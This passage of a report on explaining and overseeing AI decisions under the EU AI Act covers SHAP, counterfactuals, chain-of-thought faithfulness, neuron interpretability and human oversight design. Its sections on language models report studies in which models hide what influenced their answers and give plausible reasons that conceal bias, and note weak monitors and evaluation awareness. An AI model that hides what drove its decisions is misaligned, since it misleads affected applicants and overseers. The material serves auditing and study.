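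Some methods still work despite the theorems. Attributions are reliable for linear models. The gradient, which is the rate of change of the score at the input itself, correctly predicts the effect of very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and look at the result. If the score cannot change faster than the feature does, five random trials give a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the score by more than 1%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features at once, which is feasible for a small model. However, the assessor has to know a limit on how fast the score can change, and may not know one for a large neural network.

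The later paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) sets a weaker requirement and still reaches a largely negative result. An explanation counts as informative there if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other inputs that the score alone would have allowed. SHAP explanations fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a deep enough tree can match any finite number of them and still make any predictions on other inputs. SHAP explanations do pass for trees of limited depth if the reader knows the limit.

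These proofs concern tabular data, so they apply to call transcripts only by analogy. They also concern what a reader can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions, the kind most people use explanations to draw.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. For a caller with both symptoms, the interacting model's score would have dropped below the 40% threshold without the confusion (20%) or without the headache (30%). The additive model's score would have dropped below it without the confusion (35%) but not without the headache (45%). Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish two models that have the same Shapley values. They are also short, and the Court of Justice has indicated that they may be a sufficient explanation.

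The weakness of counterfactuals is that each one describes a single other input. Günther and colleagues proved that an arbitrary counterfactual is uninformative if the model can be any continuous function, because the result may change back right next to that point. The nearest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to the original must have the original result. In practice, software searches for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the closest.

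A prediction usually has many counterfactuals, and the provider chooses which to show. "If you had reported chest pain, the tool would have marked your call as urgent" is probably true of nearly every call the tool marked as not urgent. A poisoned caller would learn more from "if you had said that everyone in the house felt ill". The software will find that change only if someone has included it among those to try.

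### Failures in practice

The best-known early test of explanations examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a set of randomly shuffled labels, then compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. In both tests, a map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal.

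Maps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients maps were harder to judge. Scrambling just the top layers destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so someone looking at the map could easily have thought that it still explained something.

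Other researchers began to rank methods by this test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake. Random noise gets an excellent score, because one noisy map doesn't resemble the next. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods. They also found that scrambling a layer of some networks leaves the output partly intact, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same too. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, though an explanation that does not change when the model's behaviour does is still a bad sign.

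Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Günther and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2024) and Bordt and colleagues (2022), who found that explanation algorithms tend to give widely different results and that the results depend on the algorithms' settings. Some of this variation is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. In the interacting model, the importance of confusion is 20 points if the software adds confusion to a caller with no symptoms, 50 if the software removes it from a caller with both symptoms, and 35 by Shapley's average.

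Even a single explanation method can give different results after a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings of features by their overall importance to a model and found them unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. They give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 training runs that differed only in their random seed, income could rank as the main factor about half the time. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking method avoids this problem. If some equally good models rely more on income and others more on the debt ratio, a ranking that stays the same across them must either be false for some models or leave the two features unordered.

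Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and reports near-ties as ties. The average is a good guide to what the data support, but it is less suitable for explaining a decision to the person affected. That person is owed an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the deployed system normally uses one model. A provider could avoid the mismatch by deploying all the models and using their average score, because the Shapley values of an average score are the averages of the models' separate Shapley values.

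### Explanations from a party with something to hide

Günther and colleagues also cite several studies, including two by Slack and colleagues (2020 and 2021), as evidence that a malicious provider can manipulate explanations. They cite Bordt and colleagues for the conclusion that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts. One weakness is that SHAP often combines features from different people, so it queries the model about people who do not exist.

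Suppose that in one city every caller from a poor district lives far from an ambulance station, and nobody else does. The tool gives these callers a score of 30% and otherwise identical callers 60%. To divide the difference between district and distance, the software also needs scores for callers from a poor district who live near a station and callers from other districts who live far from one. If the provider builds the model to return 60% for the first group and 30% for the second, the software attributes the whole 30-point reduction to distance. If the provider swaps those two scores, the software attributes it all to district. Every real caller gets the same score either way, so nobody could tell from records of real decisions which model the provider had built.

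Günther and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a class of simple functions, SHAP explanations are informative when the data cover all combinations of features, but not when two features always have the same value.

Affected people cannot solve the problem by pooling what they receive. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs, decisions and explanations. In their framework, an explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within a region around the input, so the auditor needs other cases from that region to check it. They prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the region's share of the data. In one of their theoretical examples, a straight-line explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the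 data, where d is the number of dimensions, which is less than one case in a billion when d is 20.

This framework doesn't cover Shapley values, because they don't define a region or a rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model itself. The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets could provide some of that access, if the authority or court has someone who can use it.

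### Why edge cases are hardest to explain

An honest provider faces the same difficulty with rare inputs. Training data determine a model's behaviour where there are many examples, but elsewhere it is largely a by-product of the training method. When software explains an ordinary call about chest pain by removing or swapping words, many of the altered transcripts still resemble real calls. But when a caller reports a headache, children who are also tired, and a new boiler, removing words produces fragments unlike anything in the archive, and the explanation relies on scores that nobody has had reason to trust.

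Checking against real data is also hardest for rare cases. To check an explanation that is supposed to hold for carbon monoxide calls, an auditor needs other calls of that kind. Collecting a hundred of them, a modest number for estimating an error rate, would take five years.

Overall measures of faithfulness hide failures on rare cases, just as overall sensitivity does. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg score an explanation method by the share of cases in which its local rule is wrong too often. A method that failed only on the carbon monoxide calls would score 0.01%.

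### The case for using readable models instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations, arguing that they can be "misleading and often wrong", as Günther and colleagues quote her. She proposed using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be a copy of the model, and people could use the copy instead. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the reader can't tell which. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is interpretable.

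Post-hoc methods are usually defended on the grounds that they work with any model, so the provider doesn't have to give up accuracy. A provider can measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose by building one. Suppose a scorecard catches 9,700 of the year's 10,000 urgent calls and a neural network catches 9,800. Choosing the scorecard would mean missing a hundred more emergencies a year, which would be hard to justify to those callers on grounds of transparency. If the scorecard does as well as the network, there is little reason to use the network.

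Another reply is that some uses of explanations don't require guarantees. A developer who sees the word "flu" highlighted on a carbon monoxide call that the model missed has a useful clue to the error, even if the explanation method is sometimes wrong. Günther and colleagues accept such uses for debugging and exploration, and suggest that providers could make explanations informative by adding facts about the model, such as a limit on its complexity. But they also conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. If they are right, a provider that meets the conditions for good explanations will be close to using an interpretable model, as Rudin proposes.

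Even a readable model can mislead when its features are correlated. Caraker and colleagues found that the effect of correlated features is most extreme for the Lasso, a method that produces short linear formulas by dropping features it can do without. Given two correlated features, the Lasso may keep one and give the other no weight, and another training run may do the reverse. The formula accurately describes how the system produces its output, but it is a poor guide to which feature matters in the world.

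Rudin's argument seems stronger for rare cases than for common ones, because people can inspect how an interpretable model would calculate its prediction for a case it has never seen. A provider that needs a neural network for transcripts can still add a readable rule on top, such as always treating a headache as urgent when a second person in the home is ill. The rule will cause some false alarms during a flu epidemic, and clinicians can estimate how many.

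### Checks an assessor can run

The easiest check is whether an explanation belongs to the model in use. The assessor reruns a sample of logged calls through the deployed version and compares the scores with the log. The baseline and the Shapley values must also add up to the score. If an explanation lists 35 and 25 points on a baseline of 10%, the score should be 70%. If the logged score is 55%, the explanation may come from a different version of the model, or the software may have estimated the values from too small a sample. Such a comparison would have revealed the mismatch that the Austrian court suspected in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

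The provider should state the baseline, the definition of v and how the software fills in missing features. The assessor can then repeat the calculation with other reasonable baselines and see which reasons still appear. The assessor can also make this comparison across retrained models, though Caraker and colleagues' statistical check needs at least five. A reason that appears in only two of the five may still be true of the deployed model, but nobody should present it as a fact about emergencies.

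The explanation claim for the dispatch tool already includes a direct test of faithfulness, which compares deleting the highlighted words with deleting random ones. But deleting words leaves broken sentences, and the score may change only because the input is odd. Substituting neutral phrases from real calls is better, just as Binder and colleagues replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy to keep it closer to real data. As with accuracy, the carbon monoxide calls need a separate result.

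For rare calls, an assessor can often test the model directly instead of using attributions. If clinicians name five details that ought to matter, such as a second ill person or a gas boiler, and each can be present or absent, there are 32 versions of each call, or 640 runs for all twenty recordings. The results show exactly which combinations change the mark. Each extra detail doubles the number of runs, so the clinicians have to choose well, and the results cover only the details they chose.

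An assessor who doubts the provider's good faith should have actors record the altered calls and send them in by ordinary telephone. A provider can build a model that treats chopped-up transcripts differently from real speech, but will find it much harder to build one that treats a convincing actor differently from a real caller.

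## Explanations given by language models

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applicants. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by the Society for Human Resource Management that about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring. A language model can score a CV against a job description and add a fluent paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may not be what produced the score, but an employer may be tempted to pass them on if a rejected applicant asks for an explanation under Article 86.

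A language model produces reasons the same way it produces any other text, by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before the answer. This passage can influence the answer, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. But the answer also depends directly on the CV, and the written reasoning may not mention everything in the CV that influenced it.

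*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and other evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after the answer is settled. Unlike a long calculation, a yes or no on a CV probably isn't hard to reach without written steps, so the reasons given for it deserve more suspicion.

Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which text inserted into models' reasoning changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models rarely mentioned the inserted text. For the most blatant insertions, Qwen3-235B mentioned it only 17.9% of the time.

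### Planting a hint

In the standard test of written reasoning, a researcher repeats a question that the model has already answered, adding a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that the cues shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and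 DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out these hints was longer than reasoning that acknowledged them, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 exam questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in an average of 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8% of cases, almost twice its rate in the earlier test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

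The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. When the hint was a professor's opinion, two scoring methods gave rates of 53.9% and 97.3% for the same texts. The lower rate came from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as faithful, although a text can mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer on unrelated grounds.

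Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that users read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A recruiter who sees only the final answer is therefore much less likely to notice an improper influence than an assessor with the full record.

### Influences that arrive in documents

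Influences in real work are often harder to recognise than exam hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about a user's preferences or background. Each cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned to the model. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

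Gema and colleagues measured how often the answer followed the preference and how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to it. If answers follow the preference in half of all cases, and this decision appears in the reasoning in 60% of those, the influence is hidden in 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%, of all cases.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came in a document than in a message, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The hidden share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for documents than for messages. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. The narrowing in the Qwen 3.5 models was not an improvement, because it came mostly from a rise in the hidden share for messages.

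Using another model as a monitor helped only moderately. GPT-5.6-Luna scored a random case in which the answer had followed the cue higher than a random case in which it had not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning raised this rate by less than two percentage points.

Gema and colleagues did not test recruitment, but recruitment software often works in a similar way. For example, if a model can search a manager's emails and they suggest that the manager prefers graduates of one university, the model may rank those graduates higher and cite their "strong analytical background" as the reason. Gema and colleagues measured the rates for open-weight models, so a provider that uses a closed model needs its own figures.

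### Hidden factors in hiring and lending

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed attributes in applications for jobs, loans and university places and compared the decisions of seven models, mostly from 2025. In one loan application, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In the reasoning for the rejection, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem, while in the reasoning for the approval, good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and either would have looked sensible on its own. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

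In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, generally by 3 to 5 points. They seldom cited gender or race as a reason. For one concept related to race, Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned the subject in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Such mentions make a bias easier to find but don't remove it.

The direction of a bias can depend on the output. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in versions for women and men. Every model gave the men's versions a higher average estimate, by about 1% to 3%. The models recommended management jobs only slightly more often for men. The two studies used different models and cues, so they don't contradict each other, but a provider that has tested interview decisions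 should not assume that salary estimates are fair too.

### Looking inside the model

Anyone with a model's parameters can examine its computation as well as its text. Much of the computation takes place in neurons. Each neuron turns its input into a single number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to a running state that later layers use. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour.

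For years, most researchers considered single neurons too confusing to study. Anthropic (2023) described many of them as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to re-express the activations as a larger set of "features" with clearer meanings. The drawback is that they were then studying an approximation of the model.

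In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this indirect approach is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

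Work from Anthropic's Fellows Program supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts: the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

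Other researchers still hold that each activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context (Transformer Circuits Thread, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, one decision may involve too many neurons for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

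### What inspection can certify about one decision

Suppose an assessor finds neurons that respond to women's names, switches them off while the model scores one CV, and sees the score rise from 58 to 66. This is good evidence that those neurons lowered this applicant's score, even if the written reasons never mention gender. If the score stays the same, the assessor has learned much less. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so information about gender could also affect the score through other neurons.

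Descriptions of neurons may also fail on unusual inputs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used such descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy. But the test compared passages with random text, and telling those apart is easier than telling apart two similar CVs. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. An assessor who knew it only as "the Colorado neuron" would predict its behaviour correctly almost every time, but would be wrong in the tornado cases.

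Developers already use methods that examine a model's internals to study individual transcripts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the internal readings connect a state of the model, such as treating the situation as a test, to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. The same gap would matter in hiring, because an applicant needs to know whether a factor changed the result.

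At present, inspecting a model's internals is better at identifying possible influences on a decision than at ruling them out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in modified models. None of these methods can certify that only the stated reasons produced a decision. An outside provider can't use them on a closed model because it doesn't have the parameters.

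### Questions a recruitment provider must answer

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Their example system uses another company's language model to extract information from CVs, score applicants and prepare a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The provider's questions include:

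- Which features of a candidate does the system assume will predict performance in the job?
- How does it compute the score, and can the provider see the whole computation, including the parts that other companies run?
- Which patterns in the output would indicate a risk, such as repeated rejection of people from one linguistic background?
- Do the instructions describe the limits of the test data, including the formats and languages of the CVs?
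- What tools help recruiters to interpret a score?
- Which faults in other companies' systems, including changes to the underlying model, could cause errors?

The provider is responsible for the answers but may not have the information it needs about the model. Under the Act, the model's supplier must give the provider only a high-level description, while the fuller technical documentation goes to the authorities. Punzi and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models largely preserves this division. Article 25 calls for a written agreement on information and technical access, so the provider should negotiate one before building on the model.

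With a closed model, the provider mostly has to change inputs and measure outputs. For the first question, it can remove one item at a time from a CV and record how the score changes. The model's own written explanation is weak evidence for any of these answers unless the provider has tested whether such explanations reflect how the model actually produces its output.

### Changing one irrelevant attribute

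Suppose a provider takes 1,000 past CVs for a software job and makes two versions of each, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's. Nothing else changes. The model recommends an interview or a rejection for each version, with these invented results:

| | Man's version: interview | Man's version: rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's version: interview** | 400 | 45 |
| **Woman's version: rejection** | 20 | 535 |

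The women's versions get an interview 44.5% of the time and the men's 42%. Arcuschin and colleagues judge such differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different results. Here, only the woman's version gets an interview in 45 pairs, and only the man's in 20. The statistic is (45 − 20)² / (45 + 20), or about 9.6. If gender made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the model fails. A provider that tests ten attributes needs a stricter threshold, because one of them may fail by chance. Dividing the 5% by ten raises the threshold to about 7.9, and the model still fails.

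The provider then reads the reasoning for the 65 pairs with different results. Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor unverbalised if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of such pairs. If gender comes up as a reason in only four of the 65, the model has a bias that a recruiter could not have found by reading its explanations.

The CVs being compared must differ only in name and pronouns. "Mrs" also indicates marriage. A first name can suggest class or ethnicity, so the provider should use many names. In Keita and colleagues' main comparison, the CVs also described women and men with different adjectives. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained only about a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

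One changed result doesn't prove that gender decided that applicant's case, because a model can return different answers to identical requests. To examine a single decision, the provider can run both versions many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) used 500 responses per CV in a similar hiring task. If an applicant gets an interview in 320 of 500 runs with a woman's name and 270 of 500 with a man's, the difference of ten percentage points is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The provider then has evidence about this applicant that doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons.

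### Unusual applicants

An updated model might pass with 30 pairs favouring the woman's version and 35 favouring the man's, which gives a statistic of 25/65, or about 0.4. But the 35 could include all five applicants in the set who are returning to work after years of caring for a relative. The model would then select each of the five for interview as a man and reject them as a woman, and the test would not detect it. A separate result for those five would reveal the pattern, but only if someone had thought to check that group.

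The test also misses any mistake that affects both versions equally. If the model rejects every applicant with an unfamiliar foreign diploma, it treats women and men alike and passes. It would also pass if it rejected every applicant whose experience comes from the army, or whose CV has an unusual layout that the software garbles. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to propose attributes that people might overlook, and found that one model favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't ask for Spanish. But they could test only the proposed attributes, and only for a single software engineering job.

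A provider can write extra CVs for unusual careers and vary the diploma, employment gap or layout, as well as the name. The provider also needs experienced recruiters to decide which of these applicants deserve an interview, because a paired test only compares the model's answers with each other.

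## Setting up human oversight and measuring whether it catches errors

A provider needs to run an experiment to show that call-takers override the dispatch tool on the right calls. People often follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, even if they are free to reject it, so a quick demonstration that the override button works is not enough.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for designing oversight, developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They treat oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign to particular people and train them to do. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

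Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be "enabled" to oversee a system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that "effectively" has no meaning if nobody checks whether an oversight measure worked. In their view, a provider therefore can't use the word "enabled" to argue that the results don't matter.

### Turning Article 14 into design choices

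Each of the five abilities in Article 14 calls for decisions before the tool goes live. For the dispatch tool, they might be these:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Design choice in the dispatch centre |
|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits and notice anomalies | Call-takers get a short, regularly updated list of the kinds of call the tool has missed |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes calls that the tool gets wrong, and call-takers learn how many they caught |
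| Interpret the output | The screen shows how often calls with this score have turned out to be urgent |
| Disregard or override the output | One key sends an ambulance, without a supervisor's approval |
| Halt the system | The shift leader can switch the tool off, and the centre rehearses working without it |

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as fatigue, workload and training. They fear that providers will simply add a notice about the bias to the instructions. They think deployers should share the duty, since Article 26 requires them to give overseers "the necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority.

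Staff can have formal authority to override a system and still risk their careers by using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore asks that overriding not harm the careers of staff who work under a throughput target. If the dispatch centre ranks its call-takers by how few unnecessary ambulances they send, each override risks lowering the call-taker's ranking, so one with only a vague suspicion has a good reason to leave the mark alone.

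Time is easier to budget for. In a workshop reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Suppose the dispatch tool wrongly marks 200 urgent calls a year as not urgent and correctly marks 171,000 others as not urgent. Rechecking all 171,200 for one minute each would take about 2,850 hours, less than two full-time jobs. The centre could afford that, but the work would be dull because only one call in 856 would be an error.

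### Who oversees what

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which need different people and different information:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. The call-taker does this.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns, often over days or weeks. A clinical lead and an analyst might compare the tool's marks with hospital records, then ask the provider to retrain the model.
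- Compliance oversight enforces the law and the contract. A compliance officer might check that the centre follows the instructions for use, and suspend the tool if it doesn't.

Call-takers can't do all of this alone, because some errors are rare. If the centre has forty call-takers, each answers a carbon monoxide call once every two years on average. If the tool misses half of these calls, each call-taker meets such an error once every four years, which is too rarely to notice a pattern. Most call-takers also never learn what happened to the patient. Someone reading a year of hospital records could find all the confirmed cases in an afternoon.

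*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning model used in hundreds of American hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising this because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

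Adding overseers doesn't necessarily increase oversight. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who monitors what, who decides and who can intervene. When they filled it in for a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found that each might leave the checking to the other. The same could happen in a dispatch centre if call-takers assume that the clinical lead reviews doubtful calls, while the clinical lead sees only the calls that call-takers refer.

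The framework also lists preconditions for catching an error, which help to show where oversight failed. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. On a carbon monoxide call, the decisive detail may be that the caller's husband is ill too. The call-taker may never ask about him, and the remedy would be a scripted question. They may miss the remark because the tool's mark has just appeared, and the remedy would be a different screen. Or they may hear it and conclude that the flu is going round the family, and the remedy would be medical training. The overseer must then have the authority and skill to act, and an intervention must be feasible in the time available.

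### Handover, error detection and synergy

Oversight can have any of three aims, which Gaube and colleagues describe as increasingly demanding. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they reject wrong outputs and rely on right ones well enough that people and system together do better than either alone.

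Handover depends on skills that people may lose while the system does the work, although it seems the easiest option. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI for detecting polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a kind of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of cases before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed. A dispatch centre can check for the same problem by switching the tool off for a few hours and comparing call-takers' decisions with their earlier ones.

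Synergy is the aim vendors tend to promise in their sales material. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 101 American physicians, who wrote treatment plans for real consultation cases. The plans improved when the physicians could consult GPT-5.4, but the physicians often left out the model's valuable recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Had they included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than those of either physicians or AI alone. An overseer can therefore do harm by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

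### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory measures both kinds of mistake. Psychologists developed it for tasks that involve picking out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong "not urgent" mark. The hit rate H is the share of wrong marks that the call-taker overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct marks they override.

Two people can have different hit rates because one is better at telling right marks from wrong ones, or because one is simply more willing to override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, separates these with the standard formulas:

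d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(1%) is −2.33. The first number, d′, measures how well the person tells the two kinds of mark apart, and is zero for someone who overrides at random. The threshold, c, is higher for someone who needs more evidence before overriding.

Suppose call-takers override the tool on 100 of the 200 urgent calls that it misses (50%) and on 1,710 of the 171,000 calls that it correctly marks as not urgent (1%). Then d′, which measures their skill at telling the two kinds of call apart, is 2.33, and c, which measures their reluctance to override, is 1.16. If the centre told them to be more suspicious and c fell to zero, they would catch 88% of the missed calls with no improvement in skill. They would also send about 21,000 unnecessary ambulances a year, but a centre that reported only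 the hit rate could leave this out and present the change as a success.

### Why people miss more when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked participants to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

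Part of the reason is a sensible adjustment of the threshold. A call-taker who wants to minimise total harm should override when the evidence for an emergency is stronger than

(right marks ÷ wrong marks) × (harm of an unnecessary ambulance ÷ harm of a missed emergency)

The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable these words and this tone of voice are in an urgent call than in a non-urgent one. Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for urgent calls and one for non-urgent calls, the call-takers above override when the ratio exceeds about 15. Because there are 855 right marks for every wrong one, this threshold is the best policy if a missed emergency is 57 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance.

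Suppose a new version of the tool misses only 20 urgent calls a year instead of 200. If call-takers are as skilled as before and weigh the harms the same way, their threshold rises to a ratio of about 150, and they catch 16% of the missed calls, or about 3 of 20. Callers are much safer, because about 17 urgent calls get past both the tool and the call-takers, compared with 100 before. But the centre could no longer claim that its call-takers catch at least half of the tool's misses. An oversight claim should therefore state how many errors get through as well as the share that people catch.

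A uniform threshold is a poor fit for carbon monoxide calls because these callers describe the same symptoms as thousands of people who have flu. If the evidence on such a call reaches a ratio of only 5, a call-taker who needs a ratio of 15 to change the mark will leave it in place.

An overseer's attention also fades over time. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and a person who stops listening closely loses skill and becomes less willing to override the system. Call-takers have an advantage over someone who watches a dashboard all day, because they have to talk to the caller anyway.

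### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each. All of its suggestions for the first ten images were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

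| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
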